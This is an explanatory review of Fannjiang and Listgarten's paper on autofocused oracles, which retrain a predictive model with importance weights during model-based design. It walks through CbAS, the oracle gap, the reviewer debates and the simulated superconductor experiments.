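# "Autofocused oracles for model-based design" by Clara Fannjiang and Jennifer Listgarten

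## Designing with a predictive model outside its training data

*Autofocused oracles for model-based design* is a 2020 paper by Clara Fannjiang and Jennifer Listgarten of the University of California, Berkeley, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It concerns the design of proteins, small molecules and materials by computer. Engineers in these fields increasingly use a statistical model to predict how a candidate would perform, because making and measuring the candidate costs far more. But the best candidates usually lie outside the data used to train the model. Fannjiang and Listgarten propose retraining the model on the same data at every step of the search, with more weight on the examples that the current search would be more likely to generate. They call this autofocusing.

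One example in the paper is the search for a superconductor with a higher critical temperature, the highest temperature at which the material still superconducts. A design x describes a material, for instance by its chemical composition, and y is its critical temperature. The *ground truth*, p(y | x), is the real relation between the two, including measurement noise. The *oracle* is a regression model that predicts y in place of a laboratory measurement, and its predictions can be wrong. The designer chooses a set S of acceptable values, such as all temperatures above some threshold, and looks for designs whose critical temperature is likely to be in S. The *search model* is a probability distribution over designs, which an algorithm updates step by step to favour designs that are likely to meet this goal according to the oracle. In the *fixed-data setting*, the designer has measured temperatures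 for a set of materials drawn from a *training distribution* and will not get any more measurements.

### Why design differs from ordinary prediction

In ordinary prediction, the inputs a model receives after training mostly resemble its training data, so low error on held-out data is a good reason to trust it. A designer seeking a record critical temperature can't rely on that error, because the search has to go beyond materials like those already measured. Data are thin there, and the oracle's predictions become unreliable. Its uncertainty estimates also become unreliable. Skipping every design with a wide error bar is therefore not a dependable safeguard, since a badly wrong prediction can come with a narrow one.

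Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, illustrate the failure with a one-dimensional example in which the true function has two bumps. They trained a small neural network on noisy points from half of the domain, and its prediction kept rising in a region where the true function drops quickly to zero. An algorithm that only maximizes the prediction ends up at a design whose true value is near zero.

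Selection adds a second error to the one caused by distance from the data. Even if the oracle's errors average out to zero, a search picks the candidate with the highest prediction, which is likely to reflect both a good design and an upward error. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call the resulting overestimate a "selection tax" and prove that it can grow with the square root of ln N, where N is the number of candidates screened. If a thousand candidates are all equally good and the errors are independent and Gaussian, the highest prediction is too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. With a million candidates, it is too high by about 4.9. High overall accuracy offers little protection, since Ma and Zhao also show that a model can have an R² (a standard accuracy score, with 1 for a perfect fit) arbitrarily close to 1 and still rank the worst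 candidate first. Their theorems concern picking a winner from a pool, while the methods below move a whole distribution, but the same problem arises because any step that favours high predictions also favours overestimates.

A theoretical analysis, *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), finds that the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs is the dominant source of error in this kind of design. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) write in *Is novelty predictable?* that a designer who trusts the model too far from its data will probably "design rubbish", but one who never extrapolates cannot find anything new.

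### One iteration of the search

Autofocusing builds on methods that search with a distribution instead of a single candidate, an approach called model-based optimization (MBO). The original problem is to find the x with the greatest probability of meeting the goal. MBO looks instead for the parameters θ of a search model that give the greatest average probability:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x)}\big[P(y \in S \mid x)\big]$$

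This average cannot exceed the value at the best single design, and it equals that value if the search model can put all its probability on that design. The reformulation doesn't require gradients, so it works with any oracle, and the final distribution provides many candidates. The designer cannot compute the true probability, so they use the oracle's probability instead.

The usual tool is an estimation of distribution algorithm (EDA). One iteration goes as follows:

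1. Draw a batch of designs from the current search model.
2. Compute the oracle's probability that each design meets the goal, and turn it into a weight: the higher the probability, the larger the weight.
3. Refit the search model to the weighted batch by maximum likelihood, so that heavily weighted designs pull the distribution towards themselves.

Suppose the search model is a one-dimensional Gaussian and produces the designs 1, 2 and 3. If their weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the new mean is 2.6 and the new variance is 0.44, whereas equal weights would have given a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.67. The next batch therefore clusters more tightly around a higher value, and the cycle repeats.

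Brookes, Busia and colleagues showed in *A view of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms through the lens of Expectation-Maximization* (2019) that a large class of these algorithms (EDAs) are versions of expectation-maximization, a well-studied statistical fitting procedure. With unlimited samples and an unchanging weighting rule, an iteration never makes the objective worse. But in oracle-based design the objective is the oracle's score, which an EDA can raise at every iteration while the real critical temperatures of its designs fall.

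### CbAS: a trust region around a fixed oracle

Brookes, Park and Listgarten proposed Conditioning by Adaptive Sampling (CbAS) as a remedy. It holds the search near the data. The method first fits a generative model p₀(x) to the training inputs, as an estimate of the training distribution. It then aims for that distribution conditioned on success, where the oracle (with parameters β) supplies the probability of success. By Bayes' rule:

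$$p_0(x \mid S) = \frac{P_\beta(y \in S \mid x)\; p_0(x)}{P_0(S)}$$

Here P₀(S) is the oracle's estimate of the probability that a random draw from the training distribution meets the goal. Because the two factors in the numerator are multiplied, a design with p₀(x) close to zero gets almost no probability, however high its prediction. This happens when nothing like the design occurs in the training distribution.

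Sampling from this target directly is hard, because success is rare: of a million draws from p₀, perhaps none would break the temperature record. CbAS therefore starts with an easier goal and tightens it. In the version that Fannjiang and Listgarten use, the threshold γ at each iteration is by default the 90th percentile of the oracle's predictions for the current batch, and it never goes down. The method also draws its batches from the current search model, where good designs are less rare, and corrects for this with a ratio of densities. The weight of sample i at iteration t is

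$$v_i = \frac{p_0(x_i)}{p_{\theta^{(t-1)}}(x_i)}\; P_\beta(y \ge \gamma_t \mid x_i)$$

The second factor is ordinary EDA weighting, and the first creates the *trust region*, a limit on how far the search can move from the training data. Suppose the oracle gives material A a 0.9 chance of clearing the threshold, but the search model's density at A is ten times the training distribution's, so A's weight is 0.09. Material B has only a 0.3 chance, but the two densities there are equal, so its weight is 0.3 and it has more influence on the next search model. The limit is probabilistic, so CbAS doesn't exclude any design outright, and a design far from the data can still influence the search if its predicted chance is high enough to offset the small first factor.

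Brookes, Park and Listgarten tested CbAS on protein fluorescence, using a regression model fitted to real measurements as the simulated ground truth. They trained the oracles on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data and compared eight methods. Three optimized the oracle's output without a model of the training inputs to constrain the search, and all three moved into regions where its predictions were unreliable. CbAS reached the highest fluorescence under the simulated ground truth.

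The designer trains the oracle once, on equally weighted data, and uses the same parameters in every iteration. A trust region limits how far the search goes into areas where the oracle is inaccurate, but it doesn't improve the oracle there.

### Covariate shift, and what old data can still teach

Statisticians call this situation *covariate shift*, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. A given material has the same critical temperature whichever algorithm proposes it, but the oracle has to make predictions for a different set of materials. In most applications the modeller does not cause the shift, whereas in design the search itself causes a new one at every iteration. Fannjiang and Listgarten note in their 2023 review that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem, because one would like to train the oracle for the designs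 it will eventually have to evaluate, but those designs depend on the oracle. An EDA partly solves this problem, since the current search model specifies exactly which distribution matters at each iteration.

The standard correction is to multiply each training example's contribution to the fit by an *importance weight*, which is the search model's density at that example divided by the training distribution's density there. The weighting adds no information, but it helps when the predictive model is too simple to be right everywhere, because the weights then determine where it is wrong.

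The effect appears in a small example with four designs, x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose true values are 0, 0, 1 and 4. The oracle is a straight line. The training distribution gives each design probability 0.25, while the search model already puts more probability on designs with larger x.

| x | True y | Search probability | Importance weight | Ordinary fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.70 | −1.23 |
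| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.90 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.20 | 3.58 |

The weights raise the slope from 1.30 to about 1.60. The prediction moves much closer to the true value of 4 at x = 3, where the search model puts half its probability, but gets considerably worse at x = 0, which now has little weight. Mean squared error falls from about 0.65 to 0.54 under the search model and rises from about 0.58 to 0.70 under the training distribution.

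None of this would happen with a model that could represent the true function. A cubic curve passes through all four points, and no choice of positive weights would move it. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that, given enough data, a correctly specified model approaches the true function with or without the weights, so weighting gains nothing. They prove that the weights do matter when the model is misspecified, even for flexible nonparametric models. They also point out that very large models are closer to being correctly specified, which suggests that weighting helps a big neural network less than a straight line. Fannjiang and Listgarten hold that a real oracle is almost certainly misspecified somewhere along the search.

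Weighting can also greatly inflate the variance of the fit when a few density ratios are large, as Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) warn in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. Even in the four-point example, one design has half the total weight. A measurement error of 1 at x = 3 would change the slope of the ordinary line by 0.30 and of the weighted line by 0.42.

### The dispute over fixed data

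A designer who doubts the oracle in some region could also take measurements there. Active learning and Bayesian optimization do this by choosing new designs to test and updating the model with the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the fixed-data setting as a "zero-round" version of active learning. But active learning tests designs in uncertain regions to learn about them, whereas a designer with fixed data has reason to avoid those regions.

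A reviewer of *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (2020) objected to its restriction to a fixed dataset. On the NeurIPS review page, the reviewer asked which applications this formulation allows that active learning does not, and how much a designer gives up by forgoing even one more query. Fannjiang and Listgarten answered that however many rounds of measurement a project runs, the data are fixed at some point, and the problem they address begins there. They also cited recent protein and materials projects that had collected one labelled dataset, trained a model on it and designed from that model without further data.

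In an updated review, the reviewer credited discussion with the other reviewers for a change of mind, called the fixed-data setting "very useful" and, for this and other reasons, raised the paper's score from 5 to 7. The reviewer still rejected the claim that acquisition always ends, since many systems never stop collecting data, and suggested arguing instead that in some projects new measurements take too long or have to come in extremely large batches. The published paper kept the original argument in a footnote but softened it to say that acquisition ends for "many applications" because resources are finite.

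The reviewer's version is stronger. Every project has a last step with fixed data because measurement eventually stops, but that doesn't show that this step matters much. It matters when measurement is slow or costly, and the 2023 review makes a similar argument, noting that protein engineers want as few rounds as possible, ideally just one. The question about a single additional query went unanswered, and the paper has no experiment comparing autofocusing with one more round of measurement.

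## The oracle gap and retraining with importance weights

A designer can still change how the oracle fits the data when the data are fixed. Fannjiang and Listgarten derive a retraining rule from the error that matters in design, which is the distance between the oracle's score for a search model and the true score.

### The oracle gap and the game

The *oracle gap* is the average absolute difference, over the search model, between the true and the predicted probability that a design meets the goal:

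$$\text{OracleGap}(\theta,\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x)}\Big[\big|P(y\in S\mid x)-P_\beta(y\in S\mid x)\big|\Big]$$

The true objective is the average of the first probability, and the predicted objective is the average of the second. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values (a case of Jensen's inequality), so if the gap is e, the true objective is within e of the predicted one. For example, if the oracle predicts that 60% of the search model's designs will succeed and the gap is 0.1, the true rate is between 50% and 70%.

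The two objectives can be equal even when the oracle gap is large. For example, if an oracle's predictions are 0.3 too high for half the designs and 0.3 too low for the rest, the gap is 0.3, but the errors cancel when averaged, so the objectives are equal. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good designs, since an oracle that correctly predicts that every design will fail has a gap of zero.

Fannjiang and Listgarten treat design as a game between two players. The first sets the search model's parameters θ to raise the predicted objective, and the second sets the oracle's parameters β to lower the oracle gap. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair (θ, β) at which neither player can do better by changing only its own parameters. Their algorithm alternates between running one iteration of an ordinary MBO method with the oracle fixed and retraining the oracle with the search model fixed.

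One reviewer of Fannjiang and Listgarten's paper saw little value in the game and objected that Nash equilibria are hard to compute even with two players, so the procedure has no good convergence guarantee. Fannjiang and Listgarten replied that the game only gives a precise name to the formulation they had derived, and that the method helps in experiments even though equilibria are hard to find. They thereby concede the point about convergence, but this does little to weaken the method, because they never claimed that every equilibrium yields good designs, and the retraining rule follows from the oracle gap without the game.

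### Proposition 1

A designer cannot lower the oracle gap directly, because its formula contains the true probability, which is unknown. Proposition 1 instead bounds the gap using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted distributions of y. This divergence is the average, under the true distribution, of the log ratio of the true density to the predicted one, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If the divergence, averaged over designs from the search model, is at most ε, the oracle gap is at most √(ε/2).

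1. Take a single design x. The total variation distance δ(x) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and predicted distributions give to any set of y values. S is one such set, so the error in the probability of success is at most δ(x).
2. By Pinsker's inequality, δ(x)² is at most half the KL divergence at x. (Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, write it with a distance twice as large, which changes the constant.)
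3. Square the error from step 1 and average over the search model. The average squared error is at most ε/2.
4. By Jensen's inequality, the square of the average error is no larger than the average squared error. Taking the square root gives the result.

An ε of 0.02 limits the gap to 0.1. At ε = 2 the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The paper's superconductor experiment is close to that point before the search begins. Its simulated labels have noise with a standard deviation of 1 kelvin, and the initial oracles were off by about 7 kelvin on new designs from the training distribution. For a Gaussian oracle with a single well-chosen error bar for all designs, errors of that size imply an expected divergence of about ½ ln 50, or 1.96, and a limit of 0.99. The real oracles had a separate error bar for each design, which could lower both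 figures somewhat. Proposition 1 is useful mainly for identifying which quantity to reduce.

### From the bound to the retraining rule

The expected divergence splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x)}\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}[\log p(y\mid x)]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x)}\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid x)}[\log p_\beta(y\mid x)]$$

Only the second term depends on the oracle. To minimize the divergence, the designer therefore maximizes the oracle's average log-likelihood on designs from the search model with their true labels. Nobody has measured those designs, but the training set has true labels for designs from p₀(x). Importance sampling converts an average over one distribution into an average over another by multiplying each term by the ratio of the densities. Applied to the n training examples, it gives

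$$\beta^{(t)}=\arg\max_{\beta}\;\frac{w_1\log p_\beta(y_1\mid x_1)+\dots+w_n\log p_\beta(y_n\mid x_n)}{n},\qquad w_i=\frac{p_{\theta^{(t)}}(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

This is weighted maximum likelihood, the same kind of fit as the weighted straight line in the four-point example. The full algorithm first fits p₀ to the training inputs, uses it as the initial search model, and trains the oracle on equally weighted data. Each iteration then runs the three EDA steps (draw a batch, weight it by the current oracle's probabilities, refit the search model) and adds two more:

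1. Compute the importance weight wᵢ of every training example under the new search model.
2. Retrain the oracle on the training examples with these weights.

The oracle is never trained on its own predictions, since the designs in the batch affect only the search model. The rule requires a density that the designer can calculate for any training example. A variational autoencoder, a neural generative model popular for proteins and molecules, doesn't provide one in closed form, so a designer using one would have to estimate the weights another way. Since p₀ is a fitted model, its errors also affect every weight.

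### Why the gap is not a usable certificate

In an early version of the paper, Fannjiang and Listgarten wrote that the oracle gap can be estimated and so provides a certificate on the true objective. In the final version, they say it is "not clear how to estimate" the gap. The obstacle is the first term of the divergence, the negative entropy of the true labels. This entropy measures how much measurements of the same design vary. Retraining can ignore the term because it is the same for every β, but ε can't be estimated without it.

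Suppose the oracle's average log-likelihood over the search model is −2. If the measurement noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, then ε is 0.58 and the gap is at most 0.54. If the standard deviation is 1.5, then ε is 0.18 and the gap is at most 0.30. To calculate this bound, the designer would have to know the noise for designs that nobody has made.

In the supplement, Fannjiang and Listgarten propose monitoring a confidence interval for the oracle's error instead. Its half-width is L√(d₂/(nδ)), where L is the largest possible loss, d₂ is the average squared importance weight under the training distribution, n is the number of training examples, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For superconductors, they suggest setting L to the square of the highest plausible critical temperature. With 140 kelvin, 17,015 examples and 95% confidence, the half-width is about 670 square kelvin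 even before the search moves away from the training distribution (d₂ = 1), while the initial oracle's mean squared error was about 50. They didn't use the interval in their experiments.

### Bias, variance and the effective sample size

With equal weights, the oracle can keep making errors in the region the search is moving toward, no matter how much data there is. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe this as low variance but high bias. Full importance weighting reduces the bias but raises the variance, because the fit depends on fewer examples.

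If the oracle can represent the truth, there is no such bias to correct, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no method beats the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. If the oracle can't represent the truth, weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases, as long as the density ratio is bounded. Ge and colleagues think large modern models come close to representing the truth, but their theorem doesn't settle whether a neural oracle needs weighting, because it assumes a likelihood with a single optimum and enough data relative to the number of parameters.

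Weighting may also have less effect on a neural network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found in classification experiments that the effect on unregularized networks faded as training went on. Penalizing large parameters partly restores it, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024). Fannjiang and Listgarten stopped training their networks early, which should also help preserve the effect.

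To see how much data a weighted fit really uses, they suggest tracking the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that the weighted dataset is roughly worth:

$$n_e=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the four-point example, the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0. Their sum is 4 and the sum of their squares is 5.76, so the effective sample size is 16/5.76, or about 2.8 out of 4 points. A designer can skip retraining, or stop the search, when the effective sample size gets too low.

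But the number can look acceptable even when the weighted estimate is inaccurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accurate importance sampling typically requires about exp(D) examples, where D is the KL divergence of the target distribution (here the search model) from the one that supplied the data. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that a smaller sample probably lacks the examples that would carry most of the weight, and that the weights it does contain don't directly show what is missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a variance estimated from the same weights can be small long before the result is accurate. They suspect, but haven't proved, that related diagnostics may share this flaw.

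Before any rescaling, the weights should average about 1, as they do in the four-point example. An average far below 1 suggests that the important examples are missing.

In their reply to the reviewers, Fannjiang and Listgarten reported divergences of up to 10 for CbAS and up to 150 for DbAS, a similar method without a trust region. If these are divergences of the search model from the training distribution, then at its largest divergence CbAS would need about 22,000 examples, somewhat more than the 17,015 it had, and DbAS would need about 10⁶⁵.

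### Self-normalizing and flattening the weights

Two common techniques reduce the variance that the weights cause. One, self-normalizing, divides every weight by the sum of the weights, which gives estimates of averages a lower variance but a small bias. It cannot change which β maximizes the weighted likelihood, because it multiplies every weight by the same constant. It can still matter in practice, for instance by changing the balance between fitting the data and penalizing large parameters.

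Flattening replaces each weight w by w^α, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the weights are unchanged, and at α = 0 they are all equal, so there is no autofocusing. Fannjiang and Listgarten used α = 0.2 in their main superconductor experiment, which reduces a density ratio of 1,000 to about 4. In the four-point example, this α lowers the variance by raising the effective sample size from 2.8 to 3.9, but it also removes most of the correction. The slope of the line rises from 1.30 to only 1.36, compared with 1.60 under full weighting.

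Flattening in effect trains the oracle for a target distribution between the training distribution and the search model. If both are Gaussian with the same spread, the target at α = 0.2 is centred a fifth of the way from the training data to the search model. The divergence between the target and the training distribution is proportional to the square of the distance between their centres, so it falls from 10 to 0.4. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes two general options, collecting more samples or bringing the target closer to the data. With fixed data, only the second is possible.

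### How CbAS limits the weights

The trust region in CbAS restricts the weights as well as the search. CbAS aims for the training distribution conditioned on predicted success, so p₀(x) cancels from the importance weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_0(x\mid S)}{p_0(x)}=\frac{P_\beta(y\in S\mid x)}{P_0(S)}$$

No weight can exceed 1/P₀(S), where P₀(S) is again the predicted success rate under the training distribution. This cap also satisfies the boundedness condition of Ge and colleagues. The weights average 1 over the training distribution, so their variance is

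$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[P_\beta(y\in S\mid x)^2\big]}{P_0(S)^2}-1\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[P_\beta(y\in S\mid x)\big]}{P_0(S)^2}-1=\frac{1}{P_0(S)}-1$$

The inequality holds because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. The effective sample size is therefore at least n·P₀(S), on the same theoretical average. With 17,015 examples and a P₀(S) of 0.01, this lower bound is about 170.

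In the published supplement, Fannjiang and Listgarten state that the variance of the importance weights *equals* 1/P₀(S) − 1. This equality holds only if the oracle's probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the oracle gave every design a 0.01 probability of success, conditioning on success would change nothing, so every weight would be 1 and the variance would be zero, but the formula would give 99.

For the equality, they cite an example in which van Erven and Harremoës condition a distribution on an event in its own space. Success is an event in the joint space of designs and labels. The equality holds in that joint space, but ignoring the label afterwards can reduce the divergence and never increase it. The early version of the paper had the correct inequality. The mistake doesn't invalidate the argument, because the true variance is never higher than the stated one.

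The guarantee applies only to the ideal distribution that CbAS aims for. In practice, the algorithm computes its weights from a Gaussian or other model fitted to that distribution, and the fitted model's density ratios can be larger.

### High dimensions and rare goals

The reviewer who had questioned the fixed-data setting also objected that the variance of the importance weights grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that monitoring the variance doesn't reduce it. A trust region does reduce it, but seems to conflict with the aim of exploring beyond the data. The reviewer added that the CbAS bound is useless when P₀(S) is small, "precisely the situation in which we are most interested in autofocusing".

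The point about dimensions is right for a search model that moves freely. If the model shifts by half a standard deviation in every feature, and the features are independent, the variance formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,400 out of 17,015 with 10 features, and less than 0.01 with 60. The criterion of Chatterjee and Diaconis is much milder. It requires roughly 1,800 examples for the 60 features, though with a wide margin of error. For the distribution that CbAS aims for, the number of features affects the bound only through P₀(S). Fannjiang and Listgarten also responded with a new experiment, in which autofocusing still improved CbAS with 60 features.

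Fannjiang and Listgarten agreed that the variance explodes if P₀(S) is too small. They argued in defence that the training data must contain at least a hint of the desired property. They compared this to directed evolution, in which biologists repeatedly mutate a protein and keep the best variants. Directed evolution also needs a starting protein with some minimal function.

This is a reasonable requirement, but much of the objection remains. If none of the n training designs meets the goal, as when a designer wants to beat every material in the dataset, a realistic estimate of P₀(S) is probably not much more than 1/n, and the guaranteed effective sample size is a few examples at most. The weights vary less earlier in the search, when many training designs still reach the threshold.

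On the trust region, Fannjiang and Listgarten replied that autofocusing is meant to make the best use of the oracle wherever the search goes, not to push the search further from the data, so it complements methods that limit the search. They granted that a more formal study of how methods like CbAS can still extrapolate would be useful. The reviewer, now largely satisfied, concluded that there is a "sweet spot" where the data are moderately informative about the regions of interest but not so informative that a fixed oracle does just as well.

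Outside that range, reweighting cannot make up for missing measurements. Suppose the search in the four-point example moves towards x = 5, where there are no data. The weight concentrates on the two nearest examples, and the fitted line approaches the line through them. That line predicts 10 at x = 5, whether the true value there is 0 or 20.

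## The experiments on a one-dimensional problem and on superconductors

Fannjiang and Listgarten began with a one-dimensional problem in which they could vary how much information the training data contain about the best design. The true function has two peaks, one of about 0.40 at x = 5 and a narrower one of about 0.85 at x = 7. The training points come from a Gaussian centred at x = 3, where the function is about 0.05.

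Widening this Gaussian puts more training points near the optimum. About 1.2% of them fall within half a unit of x = 7 when the standard deviation is 1.6, and about 3.5% when it is 2.2. Fannjiang and Listgarten also varied the label noise. In the trials they illustrate, its standard deviation ranges from zero to 0.38, which is nearly the height of the lower bump.

### Why moderately informative data gave the largest gains

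Fannjiang and Listgarten ran CbAS for 100 iterations with and without autofocusing, raising the threshold until it equalled the oracle's highest prediction. They computed each search model by numerical integration instead of fitting it to samples, so a poorly fitted search model could not distort the comparison. The oracle was a kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve and penalizes it for departing from zero. Its error bar was the same for every design. They did not flatten the importance weights.

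On average over 50 trials, autofocusing raised the true objective of the final search model in every setting. The gains were largest when the data were moderately informative. Reweighting has little useful data to draw on if almost no training points lie near x = 7 or their labels are too noisy, while the fixed oracle already predicts the peak well if there are many clean points there.

In between, the data contain a few good examples that the ordinary fit underuses, partly because of the penalty in kernel ridge regression. At the default setting of the software that Fannjiang and Listgarten used, an isolated training point with a weight of 1 lifts the curve only halfway from zero to its label, while a weight of 5 lifts it five-sixths of the way. As the threshold rises and the search model moves right, the points near x = 7 gain weight, and the predicted peak can rise towards the true one.

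Autofocusing did worse than the fixed oracle in a few individual trials. The clearest cases had a narrow training distribution and no label noise. In these cases, the importance weights varied so much that the retrained oracle's error bar widened. A wide error bar gives even designs with low predictions some chance of exceeding the threshold, so the search concentrated less and the final search model put less probability near the optimum. In other trials where autofocusing did worse, the difference was negligible, either because extreme noise kept both searches from moving much or because the data already covered the optimum.

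In every trial with a wide training distribution and high noise, autofocusing did better than keeping the oracle fixed. The extreme noise influenced the fixed oracle more, while the retrained oracle fitted the points with the highest labels most closely. This worked because those points tended to be near the real optimum. Fitting them so closely could do harm in a problem where the highest labels were mostly due to noise.

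### A simulated superconductor laboratory

The larger experiment uses a dataset from *A Data-Driven Statistical Model for Predicting the Critical Temperature of a Superconductor* (Hamidieh, 2018). It lists 21,263 superconductors from a database that Japan's National Institute for Materials Science maintains. For each material, Hamidieh summarized eight properties of its elements, such as atomic mass and thermal conductivity, in ten ways, including the mean, geometric mean and range. Together with the number of elements, these summaries give 81 features per material.

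A design algorithm proposes materials that nobody has measured, so Fannjiang and Listgarten needed a substitute for laboratory measurements. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, on the whole dataset and treated its predictions as the ground truth. They kept the 60 features that the trees used most often. The model's typical error on held-out materials was 9.45 kelvin (K), about the same as Hamidieh's 9.5 K.

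They then built the designer's data in three steps:

1. Select the 17,015 materials in the lower 80% by the tree model's prediction. All of these are below 73.8 K, while the highest prediction in the full dataset is 138.3 K.
2. Fit a Gaussian to their features and draw 17,015 new feature vectors from it.
3. Label each vector with the tree model's prediction plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 K.

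The oracle was an ensemble of three neural networks, each of which outputs a predicted temperature and an error bar. Fannjiang and Listgarten ran six search methods with a fixed oracle and with autofocusing, flattening the weights with α = 0.2. Besides CbAS and DbAS, they tested four others:

- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) weights each design by an exponential function of its predicted temperature.
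- The "feedback" method (FB) keeps promising designs from earlier iterations so that the search model changes slowly.
- CEM-PI refits the search model to the tenth of the designs with the best predicted chance of beating every training label.
- CMA-ES, a leading algorithm for Gaussian search models, maximizes the same chance.

To score a run, Fannjiang and Listgarten chose the iteration with the highest 80th-percentile prediction. From its 17,015 designs, they kept the 20% with the highest predictions, about 3,400, and used the tree model to calculate their temperatures. This imitates a laboratory that can test only the most promising designs.

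### Results for the six methods

Each entry gives the result with the fixed oracle and then with autofocusing, both averaged over 10 trials with different simulated training sets. The rank correlation compares predicted with true temperatures over all designs from the chosen iteration. It is 1 if the two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | Median of top candidates (K) | Maximum (K) | Share beating the best training label (%) | Rank correlation |
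|---|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 → 76.4 | 103.8 → 119.8 | 0.11 → 3.78 | 0.05 → 0.56 |
| DbAS | 57.0 → 78.9 | 98.4 → 111.6 | 0.11 → 4.4 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| RWR | 43.4 → 71.4 | 102.0 → 114.0 | 0.05 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.65 |
| FB | 49.2 → 64.2 | 100.6 → 111.6 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 0.09 → 0.49 |
| CEM-PI | 34.5 → 67.0 | 55.8 → 98.0 | 0.00 → 1.69 | −0.16 → 0.13 |
| CMA-ES | 42.1 → 50.2 | 69.4 → 85.8 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.27 → 0.52 |

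For CbAS, the number of candidates that beat the best training label rises from about 4 to about 129 out of 3,400. Only about one in 17,000 new draws from the training distribution beats that label. For the other five methods, the median rises by between 8 K (CMA-ES) and 33 K (CEM-PI), and the maximum by between 11 K and 42 K.

All the gains in median and maximum are statistically significant, and those for CbAS reach the stricter level of p < 0.01. With ten paired trials, autofocusing must do better in at least eight to reach that level. But every trial uses the same tree model and Gaussian, so the p-values apply only to repetitions of this simulation, not to other design problems.

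With RWR, autofocusing improved the designs but seemed to make the oracle worse. The oracle's rank correlation was 0.65 with autofocusing and 0.92 without it, and its typical error was 12.7 K instead of 7.4 K. The fixed oracle's 7.4 K is close to the initial oracles' error on the training distribution, which suggests that RWR without autofocusing had not moved far from the training designs. Autofocusing probably led RWR to a region where the designs are better but prediction is harder.

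CMA-ES has no trust region, and its fixed oracle was wrong by 27,493 K on average across the trials. Autofocusing reduced the error to about 9,500 K, which is still so large that the oracle's predictions are useless.

### Full weights and other network sizes

Without flattening (α = 1), autofocusing still helped, but the median gains were smaller for all six methods. The gain fell only from 24.9 to 21.8 K for CbAS, but from 21.9 to 12.4 K for DbAS. The trust region in CbAS probably explains the difference. For CMA-ES, only the rank correlation improved significantly. The median rose by just 3.1 K and the maximum by 1.2 K.

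An early version of the paper included a random search that, with full weights, did slightly worse under autofocusing, its median falling from 48.8 to 45.9 K. The published paper has CMA-ES in its place. The random search is a counterexample to Fannjiang and Listgarten's claim that autofocusing does no harm where it doesn't help, though a mild one from a weak method.

A reviewer of Fannjiang and Listgarten's paper suggested that retraining might act like giving the oracle more capacity, and asked for a comparison with a larger fixed oracle. The published supplement has results for a larger and a smaller network. In the table for the smaller one, the columns are in a different order from their headings, so that a reader who follows the headings finds a median critical temperature of 0.06 K for CbAS. That number is the percentage of candidates beating the best label, and the median is in the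 next column. With the order corrected, the CbAS results are:

| Oracle | Parameters per network (approx.) | Median, fixed (K) | Median, autofocused (K) | Gain (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 17,000 | 46.8 | 67.0 | 20.2 |
| Main experiment | 37,000 | 51.5 | 76.4 | 24.9 |
| Larger | 84,000 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 30.7 |

Extra capacity helped the fixed oracle only slightly, and the smallest autofocused oracle beat the largest fixed one by almost 19 K. The reviewer had expected autofocusing to do better in this comparison.

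The gain also grows with network size, both here and for DbAS, FB and CMA-ES. This is surprising because importance weights should help a more flexible model less. But all these networks are tiny by current standards, and more capacity may not make an oracle more accurate far from its data. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a large pretrained model.

### Better search or better selection

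In this test, the oracle guides the search, and its predictions also determine which designs count in the score. An autofocused run could therefore score higher because its search model is better, because its oracle is better at picking out the good designs, or both.

The DbAS results help to separate these explanations. The average rank correlation for DbAS is 0.01 with and without autofocusing, so picking the top fifth by prediction was little better than picking at random. The median still rose by 21.9 K, and most of that rise must come from a better search model. For CbAS, selection probably contributes too. If predicted and true temperatures follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the average true temperature of the selected fifth is about 0.8 standard deviations above the batch average at a rank correlation of 0.56, compared with less than 0.1 at a correlation of 0.05. Fannjiang and Listgarten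 could have measured the effect of the search alone by using the tree model to get the true temperatures of each whole batch, which takes very little compute.

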